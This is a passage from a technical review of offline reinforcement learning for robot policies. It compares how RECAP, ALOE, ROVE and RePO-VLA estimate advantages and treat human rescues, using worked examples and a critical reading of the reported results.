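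During deployment, the policy's input always includes the positive advantage label. The critic does not run, so it adds no delay, and its overestimate of an action matters only if it influenced the policy's training. Q-Transformer instead searches for the highest-scoring action at every step, so overestimates can also affect which action the robot takes.

### Why asking for a positive action should help

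The mathematical argument comes from Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, who call their method CFGRL. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference policy that produced the recordings, and let $f$ be any function that is never negative and never decreases as the advantage rises. A new policy weights each action of the reference policy by $f$:

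$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\; f\big(A(s, a)\big)$$

Frans and colleagues prove that this new policy is at least as good as the reference policy. A short calculation for a single state shows why. The advantages average to zero over the reference policy's actions, so the average advantage of the new policy's actions is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \hat\pi}[A] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[f(A)\,A]}{\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[f(A)]} = \frac{\text{Cov}\big(f(A), A\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[f(A)]} \ge 0$$

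The covariance cannot be negative, because $f(A)$ never falls when $A$ rises. By a classic result, if the average advantage is at least zero in every state that the new policy visits, its expected return is at least as high as the reference policy's.

RECAP's label is one such function, with $f = 1$ for actions above the threshold and $f = 0$ for the rest. Suppose the recordings show three ways to grip the hem of a shirt:

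| Grip | Share of recordings | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| At the corner | 50% | −20 steps |
| At the middle | 30% | +60 steps |
| With both grippers | 20% | −40 steps |

The advantages average to zero, as they must. With a threshold of 0, the new policy always grips the middle and gains an average of 60 steps over the recordings. With a threshold of −30, it grips the corner 62.5% of the time and the middle 37.5% of the time, in proportion to their shares of the recordings, and gains an average of 10 steps.

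The remaining step shows how to obtain this policy without training a network to predict labels. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an action has a positive label is

$$p(I \mid s, a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid I, s)\; p(I \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

The factor $p(I \mid s)$ is the same for all actions in a state, so it drops out when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. With an exponent $\beta$ that sets how strongly the label counts, the improved policy is

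$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid I, s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right)^{\beta}$$

For $\beta = 1$, the improved policy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid I, s)$, the distribution of recorded actions that have a positive label. A network trained to imitate labelled actions can therefore produce this policy when given the positive label. Amin and colleagues use $\beta = 1$ by default and sometimes combine the labelled and unlabelled predictions to get a higher $\beta$. Frans and colleagues point out that when the label is either 0 or 1, the ideal policy is the same for every positive $\beta$, but they found that changing $\beta$ still affected performance in practice.

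Frans and colleagues also prefer this approach because the gradient of a separate label predictor could push the policy toward actions that the predictor overrates and that don't appear in the data. In advantage conditioning, the policy never receives a gradient from the critic.

The proof leaves some gaps when applied to a robot:

- It uses exact advantages, whereas RECAP estimates each one from a single recording and a learned critic.
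- It needs the average advantage to be non-negative in all states that the new policy visits, including any that the recordings hardly cover.
- In a state where no recorded action is above the threshold, the weighted policy is undefined. With a threshold of +80 steps, this would happen in the hem example, and the network's response to the positive label would depend on what it learned in other states.
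- Flow matching, which generates the continuous movements, does not give an exact likelihood. Amin and colleagues justify their training loss only roughly, as a lower bound on the likelihood.

#### The alternatives

Amin and colleagues considered two common ways to turn a critic's scores into a policy. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly to make high-scoring actions more likely, but they usually need the likelihood of an action under the policy. Weighted regression, which implicit Q-learning uses to train its policy, works with large models, but Amin and colleagues object that it discards or gives very little weight to much of the data, making it a kind of filtered imitation.

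Advantage conditioning trains on all the data. The network still learns from poor actions how the robot moves and how objects respond, and the negative label distinguishes these actions from good ones.

RLinf's implementation departs from this by default, leaving poor actions unlabelled instead of giving them a negative label. It also drops the label from 10% of the positive examples. If 30% of the data are positive, only about 4% of the unlabelled examples are good actions, so the unlabelled policy no longer represents the reference policy in the formula. This does not matter at the default $\beta = 1$, where the formula reduces to the labelled policy.

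### Corrections and the order of training

When a person takes over the robot, the team labels all of that person's actions positive, whatever advantage the critic estimates. In the November 2025 paper, Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if human experts always provide good corrective actions. The proof above does not cover these labels, because they do not depend on the advantage.

In the more cautious RSS version, Amin and colleagues write that the critic could in principle label corrections too, but that they chose positive labels, following the usual practice of treating interventions as expert behaviour. They concede that operators cannot guarantee the best possible behaviour and that taking over can disrupt the task. They see corrections as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not find alone, while the robot's own episodes remain important for learning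 from its successes and failures. The critic labels those episodes and the parts of corrected episodes in which the robot acts alone.

For each task, training proceeds as follows:

1. Engineers fine-tune the pre-trained policy on demonstrations of the task, with a positive label on every action. They found that this gave slightly better results than labels from the critic.
2. The usual cycle of recording episodes, training the critic, labelling actions and retraining the policy then runs for one or more rounds, each time on all the data recorded for the task.

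Each round starts from the pre-trained critic and policy, not those of the previous round, which the team found helped avoid drift over several rounds. Old episodes stay in the dataset, so an action that an earlier critic overrated can still return through the data, but errors in the previous critic's weights do not pass directly to the next critic.

In the RSS version, Amin and colleagues also report that a round takes an average of 200 hours of computing on a single H100 processor, with a range of 20 to 520 hours. Their overview of the algorithm now shows the positive labels in step 1. The earlier overview contradicted the text by showing the critic labelling the demonstrations. The main steps did not change.

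### Tasks and data

The experiments used fixed pairs of robot arms with simple grippers and three cameras. The team collected the following data with the policies it was improving:

| Task | Time limit | Measure of success | Data from deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | One item folded and stacked | 300 autonomous episodes in each of two rounds |
| Diverse laundry | 500 s | A button-up shirt folded and stacked | 450 autonomous episodes and 287 with corrections |
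| Strict T-shirt | 200 s | Shirt folded with the collar centred and facing up | 600 episodes in each of two rounds |
| Double espresso | 200 s | All steps done without a serious mistake, such as a spill | 414 autonomous episodes and 429 with corrections, in one round |
| Box assembly | 600 s | Flat cardboard turned into a labelled, stacked box | 600 autonomous episodes and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds |

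In the diverse laundry task, the robot trained on 11 types of clothing, but the measurements cover only the button-up shirt, one of the hardest items. The main text of both versions describes the 600 box assembly episodes as autonomous trials, but the appendix calls them demonstrations.

### Success rates and speed

Amin and colleagues report the success rate and the throughput, which is the number of successes per hour. Their most useful baseline is π*0.6 after step 1, which has learned from demonstrations of the task but not from its own episodes. Compared with this model, the final policy more than doubled the throughput on diverse laundry and espresso, and cut the failure rate by about half. It succeeded in at least 90% of attempts on every task except diverse laundry.

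The figures for espresso are inconsistent. Amin and colleagues also write in the post that the espresso success rate more than doubled. If it ended at 90% or more, it must have started below 50%, so the failure rate would have fallen by a factor of more than five, not two. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Throughput can rise because the robot works faster, even if it doesn't make fewer mistakes. On T-shirts and shorts, the success rate was already close to its maximum after step 1, and it exceeded 90% after the first round. The second round mainly made the robot faster. Over both rounds, throughput rose by 50% without human corrections. This is expected with a reward that penalizes every step, because once nearly all attempts succeed, speed is the main difference left for the critic to learn.

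In box assembly, the success rate rose in both rounds, but throughput fell after the first round and then doubled in the second. Since throughput is the success rate multiplied by the number of attempts per hour, the robot must have attempted fewer boxes per hour after the first round. Amin and colleagues attribute the slow start to the task's length, which meant it needed more data. The final policy succeeded about 90% of the time at both folding and labelling the box, and most of the remaining failures happened because the robot ran out of time.

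The team also ran long demonstrations in which the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home and assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. These show that the policy can work for hours without a breakdown, but they include no comparison with another model. Results from Physical Intelligence's customers do not provide one either, because the company labels the models in its customer deployment charts as supervised fine-tuning of π0.5 and π0.6.

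### Comparisons with other training methods

Amin and colleagues compared advantage conditioning with two alternatives, training each on the T-shirts and shorts task with the data collected for the final policy. The alternatives were advantage-weighted regression (AWR) and a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Both fell far short of RECAP in throughput and struggled to improve on the model from step 1. AWR had a reasonable success rate but produced slower movements. PPO was stable only when the team limited it to very small changes, and then it did not perform well.

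The two alternatives learned from episodes that RECAP's better policies had produced, which favours them in this comparison. But they started from the ordinary π0.6, while RECAP started from a model that had already learned to use advantage labels in pre-training. The gap therefore reflects both the method and the starting point, and it comes from a single task.

The RSS version adds a test in which Amin and colleagues left out the robot's autonomous episodes and trained a policy only on demonstrations and corrections. This policy did worse than the full method on T-shirts and shorts. They write that the relative value of corrections and autonomous episodes depends on the task, but that using both generally works best. However, they also report collecting no corrections for this task while improving the policy, so the policy in this test may have learned from little more than demonstrations.

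None of these tests isolates the effect of the critic's labels. The most direct way to do that would be to train the same policy on the same episodes with every action labeled positive, and compare it with the policy trained on the critic's labels. If the difference were small, most of the gain would come from the additional data, and errors in the critic would matter less. The first fine-tuning stage already uses only positive labels, so most of the software for this test exists.

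RLinf's version of RECAP gives some independent support. The project collected 4,096 episodes of one simulated task with a policy that succeeded 48.8% of the time, and one round of RECAP, with a failure penalty of 300 and a lookahead of ten steps, raised the success rate to 66.5%. The task was chosen so that the policy had room to improve, and no other task was tested. This result also lacks a comparison with imitation learning on all the same data.

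### Removing one mistake from a shirt-folding policy

The strict T-shirt task tests whether RECAP can remove a specific error. Each episode began with an orange T-shirt lying flat in a position that often led the model from step 1 to fold it incorrectly. After two rounds of 600 episodes, the policy succeeded 97% of the time and worked quickly.

Amin and colleagues present this experiment as learning without corrections or additional demonstrations, but their appendix lists about 1,000 autonomous episodes and 658 with corrections. The RSS version still describes the data as entirely autonomous. If the policy did learn from corrections, people may have shown it the solution, and the result would be weaker evidence that the critic identified the good actions.

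Every episode in the experiment also started from the difficult position, so the critic could compare hundreds of attempts from nearly the same state, which helps average out luck. If a half-dropped shirt appeared in only three of 600 episodes, the critic would have almost nothing to compare. Amin and colleagues did not test such rare states separately.

The overall success rates reported by Amin and colleagues would hardly reveal a problem in rarely visited states. If 1% of attempts reach a particular state and the robot always fails in it, the success rate falls by at most one point, which is less than the standard error of about 1.3 points for 300 trials at a 95% success rate. They also tested each policy in the setting where they had collected its data, so the tests contained few situations that were new to the critic.

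The RSS version of the π*0.6 paper describes the number of bins, the advantage threshold and the labelling of corrections as practical choices that may not be optimal, and recommends more systematic studies of how sensitive the results are to them.

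## Rare states and human rescues: why values from mixed rollouts mislead

A critic fit to recorded returns, such as the one for π*0.6, never estimates the value of untried actions, but it can still be wrong about states that the robots reached. Few episodes reach a state such as a half-dropped shirt, and their outcomes depend partly on luck. People also often step in before it is clear what the robot would have achieved alone.

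In an invented example, a shirt is slipping out of a robot's gripper. Values run from −1 for a failure to 0 once the task is finished. Without human help, the robot fails four times in five, for a return of −1, and otherwise finishes with a return of −0.3. The value of this state when the robot acts alone is therefore $0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times (-0.3) = -0.86$.

### Few episodes, luck and look-alike states

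Suppose only three episodes reached the near-drop and nobody intervened. If the critic fits these episodes exactly, it learns the average of their three returns:

| Outcome of the three episodes | Chance | Value the critic learns |
|---|---|---|
| All fail | 51% | −1.00 |
| One succeeds | 38% | −0.77 |
| Two succeed | 10% | −0.53 |
| All succeed | 1% | −0.30 |

The typical error is 0.16, or 32 seconds of work in a task where −1 stands for 200 seconds. But the labels in RECAP's improvement rounds depend on what changes within one second. Reducing the typical error to one second would take about 3,100 episodes that reached the near-drop.

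Part of the error cancels because, while the shirt keeps slipping, the values at the start and end of each second are wrong by the same amount, so their difference is still right. But the error does affect the scores of the movements that matter most, those leading into and out of the near-drop.

A large network can also memorise a rare episode. If the critic's value at every step equals that episode's return, the advantage over $N$ steps is

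$$r_t + \dots + r_{t+N-1} + G_{t+N} - G_t = 0$$

Every movement in the episode then looks average, including the one that caused the slip. Amin and colleagues try to prevent such overfitting by also training the critic on a small amount of image-and-text web data.

The opposite error occurs when the network treats a rare state as a common one. On camera, a shirt that is starting to slip looks much like a shirt in a firm grip. Suppose the critic cannot distinguish three near-drops from 27 firm grips that each have a value of −0.25. It then learns a value of about −0.31 for all 30, so the near-drops look almost harmless. Earlier camera images may help separate such cases.

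Two published observations fit this explanation. In *ROVE*, a critic without extra training videos overrated moments when a humanoid had wiped away only part of the writing on a whiteboard. *RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined SARM, a model that estimates task progress. SARM's estimates usually followed the order of the steps but sometimes rose after a physical failure, probably because the scene still looked partly complete. Both observations come from inspecting recordings, so they show that the error occurs but not how often.

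### The value of a policy that nobody will run

More recordings reduce the errors caused by luck, but they do not help if they describe the wrong policy. Suppose many episodes reach the near-drop, and in half of them a person takes over and saves the shirt, with a return of −0.3. The other half average −0.86. If the whole rescued episode counts as a success, a critic fitted to the returns learns

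$$0.5 \times (-0.3) + 0.5 \times (-0.86) = -0.58$$

This average is correct for the recordings, but the recorded robot had a rescuer beside it half the time. The robot is much more likely to fail on its own.

People tend to take over when a situation looks dangerous, so rescues raise the recorded value of dangerous states in particular. This can reverse the ranking of two movements. Suppose the robot has a poor grip on the shirt and either lifts it at once, which leads to the near-drop, or puts it down and grips again. Gripping again has a value of −0.70, because the robot often runs out of time, and nobody intervenes because nothing looks wrong. The recordings contain both movements equally often:

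| Movement | Value of the result in the recordings | Advantage | Value for the robot alone | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift at once | −0.58 | +0.06 | −0.86 | −0.08 |
| Put down and grip again | −0.70 | −0.06 | −0.70 | +0.08 |

With a threshold of 0, the critic would give the risky lift a positive label and the careful movement a negative one.

Data from older policies also distort the values, usually in the other direction. Suppose the latest policy has learned to save the shirt four times in five, so the near-drop is worth −0.44. If the data contain 100 unassisted attempts by older policies and 20 by the new one, the critic learns −0.79 and underrates states that the new policy handles well. Yang and colleagues make this argument about recovery movements that a policy has only recently learned.

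The mixture can also change quickly. When Yang and colleagues trained a robot to sort phone accessories into a box, people controlled it in 81.2% of the recorded frames at first and in 6.0% by the end. A critic fitted to all the returns would average over both periods.

#### Is the mixture the right reference after all?

The proof by Frans and colleagues that advantage conditioning improves a policy supports using the mixed value, because it takes the mixture as its reference and requires the mixture's own advantages. On this view, −0.58 is the right number.

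However, the recorded returns do not exactly match those of the reference policy in the proof. That policy chooses its action independently in each state, whereas a person who takes over usually stays in control. Suppose saving the shirt takes two movements, which the person always performs correctly and the robot never does. If the person took half the recorded actions at each step, the reference policy performs both movements correctly 25% of the time, but half the recorded episodes that reach the near-drop succeed because the same person makes both movements.

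A stronger defence of the mixed value is that the robot also learns from the rescues. If retraining raises its own success rate after the near-drop from 20% to 60%, the value becomes exactly −0.58. The mixed value is then a good forecast of the next policy's value, although it is too high for the present one. How misleading the mixed value is therefore depends on how well the robot can copy the person's movements. This is hard to know in advance, especially for movements that rely on a sense of touch the robot lacks.

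### How systems score a rescued episode

Much depends on how the training software scores an episode that the robot nearly lost and a person saved. Four recent systems do this differently:

| System | Steps before the takeover | The person's steps |
|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues | Rewards follow the outcome of the episode, and the critic sets the label | Always a positive label |
| Yang and colleagues | The segment ends as a failure, with a penalty equal to the average length of an attempt | The critic sets the training weight |
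| *ROVE* | A penalty worth 500 steps follows, once the person has adjusted to the robot | The critic sets the label |
| Liufu and colleagues | A fixed value of 0 for the movements that caused the error | A fixed value of 1 for the correction |

When a human takes over and saves an episode, the reward formula used by Amin and colleagues gives the steps before the takeover the return of a success. This produces the value of −0.58 in the example.

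Marking the robot's segment as a failure removes much of this effect, but it is harsh, because the robot would have saved the shirt alone one time in five. It also does not fully solve the problem for a state-value critic. The last image before the takeover and the first one after it are nearly identical, yet one has a return of −1 and the other −0.3. If the critic averages them and half the visits were rescued, it learns

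$$0.5 \times (-0.86) + 0.25 \times (-1) + 0.25 \times (-0.3) \approx -0.76$$

This is closer to −0.86 but still too high, because a state-value critic's input does not include whether the robot or a person is in control. An action-value critic can separate the two cases if the person's actions differ from the robot's.

### ALOE: scoring actions for the current policy

Yang and colleagues built ALOE (Action-Level Off-Policy Evaluation) to estimate what the current policy would achieve, using data produced mostly by other policies and people. ALOE estimates values for whole action chunks, computes targets with the current policy, uses an ensemble to keep estimates conservative, and limits the training weights.

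The critic $Q(s_t, a_{t:t+H})$ scores 50 commands at once, which take about 1.7 seconds at 30 commands a second. Its target is

$$y_t = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^H\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[Q(s_{t+H}, a')\big]$$

The first term adds up the rewards that the robot or person collected during the chunk. The second estimates the rewards that would follow if the current policy $\pi$ took over at that point, using chunks sampled from that policy. The second term is zero if the segment ended.

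In Q-Transformer, a multi-step target could undervalue a good movement because a poor one followed it. ALOE avoids this within each 50-command chunk because its critic scores the whole chunk as one action. Each update also moves reward information back 50 steps.

The software trains two critics on the same target and uses the lower of their two estimates to score actions for the policy. The advantage compares a recorded chunk with what the current policy would do in the same state:

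$$A = Q_{\min}(s_t, a_{t:t+H}) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[Q_{\min}(s_t, a')\big]$$

The policy then imitates the recorded chunks, each with the weight

$$w = \exp\big(\text{clip}(A/\beta,\, -\epsilon,\, \epsilon)\big), \qquad \beta = 0.5$$

The clip keeps $A/\beta$ between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, so no single chunk can dominate training. With $\epsilon = 1$, the weights would stay between 0.37 and 2.7. The policy only imitates recorded chunks and receives no gradient from the critic, so a wrong score can give a recorded movement too much weight but cannot directly push the policy towards an unrecorded one.

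In the shirt example, an accurate ALOE critic would give the near-drop a value of −0.86. A person's catch would let the robot finish normally and raise the value to −0.3, so the catch would have an advantage of +0.56. If the near-drop had the mixed value of −0.58, the same catch would have an advantage of +0.28. On this scale and without the clip, the accurate critic would give the catch a weight of 3.1 instead of 1.8, so the policy would learn more from the rescue.

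#### The four real tasks

Yang and colleagues tested ALOE on two-armed robots with π0.5, a 3-billion-parameter VLA. The four tasks were to put a phone into a tight container and close the lid, fold a T-shirt, empty two bins onto a conveyor belt, and do what they call phone assembly, which is placing four phone accessories in their positions.

Training started from 50 or 150 demonstrations per task. In each round, people collected new data until they had 50 successful episodes, or about 100 for phone assembly. The critic then trained for 10,000 steps and the policy for 5,000.

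The main comparisons were:

- DAgger, which imitates the successful data, including people's corrections, without a critic.
- AWR, which uses the same kind of weighted imitation as ALOE but a state-value critic fitted to returns.
- RECAP, which uses the same state-value critic but trains the policy with advantage labels. Yang and colleagues tested it only on phone assembly.

The final success rates, with 60 trials per task, were:

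| Task | Start | DAgger | AWR | RECAP | ALOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone packing | 5.0% | 43.3% | 65.0% | – | 80.0% |
| Laundry | 15.0% | 43.0% | 52.2% | – | 58.7% |
| Sorting | 5.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% | – | 87.0% |
| Phone assembly | 10.0% | 55.0% | 80.0% | 70.0% | 95.0% |

ALOE did best on every task. Its 15-point lead over AWR on phone assembly is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. The lead on phone packing is less certain, at nearly two standard errors, and random variation would often produce leads as large as those on laundry and sorting. Several success rates, such as 58.7%, don't match a whole number of successes out of 60, so they may be averages over separate rounds of testing.

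The 25-point gap to RECAP is large, but the team applied RECAP's labels to π0.5 rather than π*0.6, and π0.5 had not learned to use them in pre-training. They also labeled only the top 10% of the robot's own actions positive, whereas Amin and colleagues generally used about 40%. AWR beat this version of RECAP by ten points with the same kind of critic, so part of the gap must come from how the policy was trained or from chance.

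#### What the ablations show

To find out where the gains come from, Yang and colleagues removed parts of the critic in stages. The full system succeeded in 58.7% of laundry trials. When they hid the actions from the critic but kept the bootstrapped targets, the rate fell to 50.3%. When they also replaced those targets with recorded returns, it fell to 45.0%.

The order fits the paper's argument that both parts help, but each figure has a standard error of about 6.4 points, so neither drop is conclusive alone. The last variant also closely resembles the AWR baseline, which scored 52.2% on the same task. The seven-point gap between these two similar systems is about as large as the differences the ablation is meant to explain.

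They also varied the chunk length on phone packing. Going from one-step targets to 50-step chunks raised the robot's success rate from 70% to 85% and its speed from 52.9 to 83.3 tasks an hour. Speed rose steadily across the four lengths they tried, which is the clearest trend in their ablations.

The test of pessimism used objects that the robot had not seen in training:

| Critics | Success on unseen objects |
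|---|---|
| Average of two | 45% |
| One | 60% |
| Lower of two | 70% |
| Lowest of four | 75% |

Taking the minimum seems to help. But there is no obvious reason for the average of two critics to be 15 points worse than a single critic, which again suggests that chance plays a considerable part.

On the same kind of test, with unfamiliar objects, AWR, which learns from a state-value critic, succeeded 38.8% of the time, while DAgger, which uses no critic, succeeded 62.5% of the time. The two were about equal on familiar objects. The experiment does not show why AWR did worse on unfamiliar ones, but the critic may have given high weights to movements that suited particular objects.

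Removing the clip from the weights lowered success by only two to five points on three tasks, but the policy's training loss varied eight times as much. The clip therefore seems to matter mainly for stable training.

#### Probes with meaningless actions and empty grasps

Yang and colleagues also found that, in similar states, the critic scored recorded actions that led to success higher than those that led to failure. They then fed the critic meaningless actions, such as random shaking, while the robot was inserting the phone. The critic scored these lower than the actions that led to a precise insertion.

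This is reassuring, since a critic that overrates unrecorded actions might have rated the shaking highly. But random shaking is easy to recognise as bad. Plausible errors, such as an insertion that is a few millimetres off, would be a harder test, and a trained policy is much more likely to propose them.

On the same phone-assembly recording, ALOE's critic gave high advantages to the movements in which the robot approached and grasped an accessory. The return-fitted critic of AWR and RECAP gave high advantages to moments when the gripper had closed on nothing. This state-value critic probably scored the empty grasp as progress because a closed gripper above a tray usually appears just after a successful grasp. In RECAP, such an error can give the empty grasp a positive label.

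Finally, they compared predicted values with the actual returns when the current policy ran. The linear correlation was 0.96 for ALOE and 0.76 for the return-fitted critic, but the rank correlations were much closer, at 0.93 and 0.91. Both critics can therefore distinguish early moments from late ones. But a high correlation over whole episodes does not show that a critic can rank two movements in the same state, and that ranking matters most for training the policy.

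### The risk that ALOE takes back on

ALOE's targets include the critic's own estimates for action chunks that the current policy proposes but that robots may never have executed. A critic fitted to returns avoids this risk. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that ALOE combines all three parts of the deadly triad and that the recordings provide little coverage of many of the current policy's actions.

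After a person catches a slipping shirt by the hem, the robot is in a state that perhaps no robot has reached alone. ALOE's target depends on how well the current policy would continue from there, so if the policy has never tried, the critic has to extrapolate. A critic fitted to returns has a recorded outcome for this state, but that outcome reflects the person's actions. ALOE therefore estimates a more useful quantity from less evidence. Letting the robot take control again after the catch would supply the missing evidence.

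Several features of ALOE limit the damage:

- The policy learns by imitating recordings, so most of the chunks it proposes should resemble recorded ones.
- The target averages over the policy's proposals and takes no maximum, which avoids the direct form of maximisation bias.
- The discount factor is 0.99 per command, or about 0.61 over a chunk. If every update added the same error, the total would grow to at most about 1.5 times that error, compared with 49 times in the earlier Q-learning example.

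The strong discount also makes the critic short-sighted. A failure 20 seconds ahead counts for only about 0.24% of its full penalty, so the mistake that causes it barely lowers the current value estimate, and laundry episodes can last more than five minutes. Mistakes like the angled portafilter grip in the espresso task may be harder to trace if their effects appear late.

The ensemble is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Its two critics are separate outputs of one six-layer transformer and share most of their weights, so they may make the same mistake. The lighter ensembles that Ghasemipour and colleagues tested in mazes also shared most of their weights, and they mostly failed. In addition, ALOE's formulas use the minimum only to score chunks for the policy. The training target is not pessimistic, so an overestimate can still spread from later states to earlier ones.

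ALOE's critic scores a chunk as if the robot executed all 50 commands, but the robots replanned after 25 commands in phone packing and after five in the other tasks. ALOE's values therefore do not exactly describe the current policy either, though they probably describe it better than an average over several months of data would.

Yang and colleagues report no instability during training. The main limitation they state is that the method still needs people to supervise the robots. They do not report separate results for rare states, but in the closest test, they disturbed the shirt while the robot was folding it. ALOE recovered in 92.3% of trials, DAgger in 88.5% and AWR in 84.6%. These differences are too small to show that one method handles such states better.

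### ROVE: optimistic values from imperfect rescues

Even successful rescues can mislead a critic, because people do not always perform them well, particularly with humanoid robots. In *ROVE*, the operator wears a motion-capture suit and a virtual-reality headset, and must match the robot's pose before taking control of its body and hands. This helps explain why the first movements after a takeover are hesitant.

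The method divides a rescued episode into three stages: the robot's own attempt, the operator's adjustment and the recovery. The failure penalty falls at the end of the adjustment, so it lowers returns in the first two stages but not in the recovery. The critic then labels the movements, marking the top 30% by advantage as positive.

This critic's optimistic expectile ($\tau = 0.7$) suits a policy that can learn the good recoveries. Without the penalty, which lowers the value of states that lead to a takeover, it would make the rescue problem worse. In the shirt example, 60% of all visits to the near-drop end with −0.3 and 40% with −1. The average is −0.58, while the 0.7-expectile is about −0.46, even further from the robot's own value of −0.86.

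The critic also learns from 180 videos per task of people doing the task themselves, half of them failures. These include partly finished and nearly failed states that the robot data rarely cover. With the videos, the critic correctly gave lower values to the half-wiped whiteboard. This evidence comes from only one held-out recording, but the approach directly addresses the lack of examples. ALOE's action-value critic could not use such videos without converting the movements into robot actions.

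The experiments covered two tasks, wiping a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster. Each task started with about 220 demonstrations, and the team added 69 to 104 episodes per round. After three rounds, success had risen from 45.0% to 80.0% on the whiteboard (20 trials per policy) and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster (30 trials per policy).

A method that imitated all the operators' takeover movements did worse on both tasks than the policy trained only on demonstrations, and it often hesitated. This is evidence against treating every human movement as good, at least for humanoids. Doing so may cause less harm on robot arms, where takeovers are smoother.

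The new method also outperformed, on average, a version of RECAP that used the same data and penalties but fitted its critic differently and gave every movement after the adjustment a positive label. Because the methods differed in both ways, it is unclear from this comparison whether the gain came from optimism or from letting the critic judge the recoveries.

When the critic looked 16 steps ahead, the robot wiped the whiteboard in 80% of trials, compared with 65% at 50 steps. The paper suggests that the longer window makes labels less responsive to local progress. The difference is three trials out of 20, so it could be chance.

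In simulated mazes, the method performed about as well as implicit Q-learning. But the simulated physics is deterministic, so the test provides little evidence about whether an expectile over outcomes credits actions for lucky outcomes when a robot handles cloth or bread.

The paper lists further limits. The policy itself does not learn from the human videos, the robot has no wrist cameras or sense of touch, and the team has not tested the method on tasks that involve walking. The method improves the policy in separate rounds rather than while the robot works.

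### RePO-VLA: creating rare states on purpose

ALOE and *ROVE* try to learn better values from the rare states that happen to occur. Liufu and colleagues instead create more of these states. In simulation, their software disturbs a robot at a critical moment, for example by closing the gripper too early or opening it during a lift. A planner with full knowledge of the scene then recovers from the disturbance. Of 16,912 attempted disturbances, 6,392 yielded usable recoveries. On real robots, operators deliberately steer the arms into a bad state and then back to a good one.

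Such data would mislead an ordinary return-fitted critic. If every recorded near-drop ends with an expert rescue, the critic learns a value of −0.3 for it, and dropping the shirt halfway looks nearly free. RePO-VLA avoids this by not deriving most of its values from returns. The value is an extra input to the policy during training, and its source depends on the type of recording:

- Successful attempts and corrections get a value of 1.
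- The movements that led into the bad state get 0.
- A failed attempt without a correction gets $v_t = V\,(1 - t/T)^3$.

In the last case, $V$ measures how closely the attempt resembles successful ones, according to a model that compares videos. The factor $(1 - t/T)^3$ reduces the value as the failure approaches. If $V$ is 0.6, the value falls from 0.6 at the start to 0.25 a quarter of the way through and 0.08 at the halfway point. The policy can still learn a good approach from an attempt that ended badly. When the robot runs, the input is always 1, much like RECAP's positive label.

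These values are simple and robust to lucky outcomes, but coarse. Every step of a slow success gets the same value as every step of a fast one, so the robot cannot learn from them to work faster. They also rest on the assumption that every correction is good, which the humanoid experiments call into question.

#### Do the values help?

The most useful test uses one task, folding a towel. Liufu and colleagues trained two policies, one with the value input and one without, on the same mixture of successes, failures and recoveries, with the same starting point and number of steps. The policy with values succeeded in 70% of normal trials and 70% of trials in which a person disturbed the robot, compared with 20% of each for the policy without values. Overall, that is 14 successes out of 20 versus four out of 20, which is unlikely to be chance. The published π*0.6 experiments lack this kind of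 control.

Raw failure data can badly hurt imitation. On the same task, a policy that imitated complete recovery episodes, including the mistakes, never succeeded in ten normal trials. When the team kept only the corrections from those episodes, success returned to 40%, the same as with successful demonstrations alone. Liufu and colleagues explain that the policy may learn to treat the mistake as a trigger for the correction. Since their policy sees only the current moment, a simpler explanation is that it learned to make the mistakes.

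SARM's progress estimates sometimes rose after failures. Using them raised success to 50% in normal trials but left it at 20% under disturbance, which fits the idea that such estimates are least reliable in the states where a robot needs to recover.

The benefit depended on the amount of data. With 50 recovery episodes per task, the value-conditioned policy succeeded in 30% of disturbed trials across four tasks, compared with 37.5% for a policy that simply imitated the corrections and 20% for π0.5. On two of the tasks, the team then increased the recovery data:

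| Training data | Normal trials | Disturbed trials |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, successful demonstrations only | 35% | 20% |
| RePO-VLA, 50 recoveries per task | 40% | 30% |
| RePO-VLA, twice as many | 70% | 65% |
| RePO-VLA, four times as many | 80% | 75% |

Each figure averages 20 trials. Liufu and colleagues conclude that 50 recoveries were too few for the policy to model the failure and recovery regions reliably. They do not claim that values help at every data size.

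In simulation, RePO-VLA succeeded in 37% of disturbed trials with unchanged scenes and 43% with randomised ones, compared with about 15% for π0.5. π0.5 was not trained on recoveries, so the gap reflects differences in both data and method. The paper reports 50 trials per task, but RePO-VLA's disturbed success rates on individual tasks are all multiples of 10%, which would be more likely with ten.

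#### The comparison with RECAP

Liufu and colleagues also compared their method with the offline part of RECAP, using RLinf's reproduction. Both started from π0.5 and had the same number of training steps and the same amount of recovery data. The operators did not know which policy was running, and a fixed schedule determined when and how they disturbed the robot. The results on pouring water and folding a towel were:

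| Method | Normal trials | Disturbed trials |
|---|---|---|
| RECAP, 50 recoveries | 55% | 30% |
| RECAP, 100 recoveries | 75% | 60% |
| RePO-VLA, 100 recoveries | 70% | 65% |

With 100 recoveries, the methods differ by one trial out of 20 in each condition, and Liufu and colleagues say that neither result shows one method to be better. The comparison also leaves out RECAP's repeated rounds of practice.

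The datasets also differed in content. RECAP's came from ordinary attempts by π0.5, in which severe failures were less common, while RePO-VLA's contained many deliberate slips and displacements. Yet when the recovery data doubled, success rates under disturbance roughly doubled for both methods, from 30% to 60% for RECAP and from 30% to 65% for RePO-VLA. On these two tasks, the number of recoveries seems to have mattered more than the method of scoring them.

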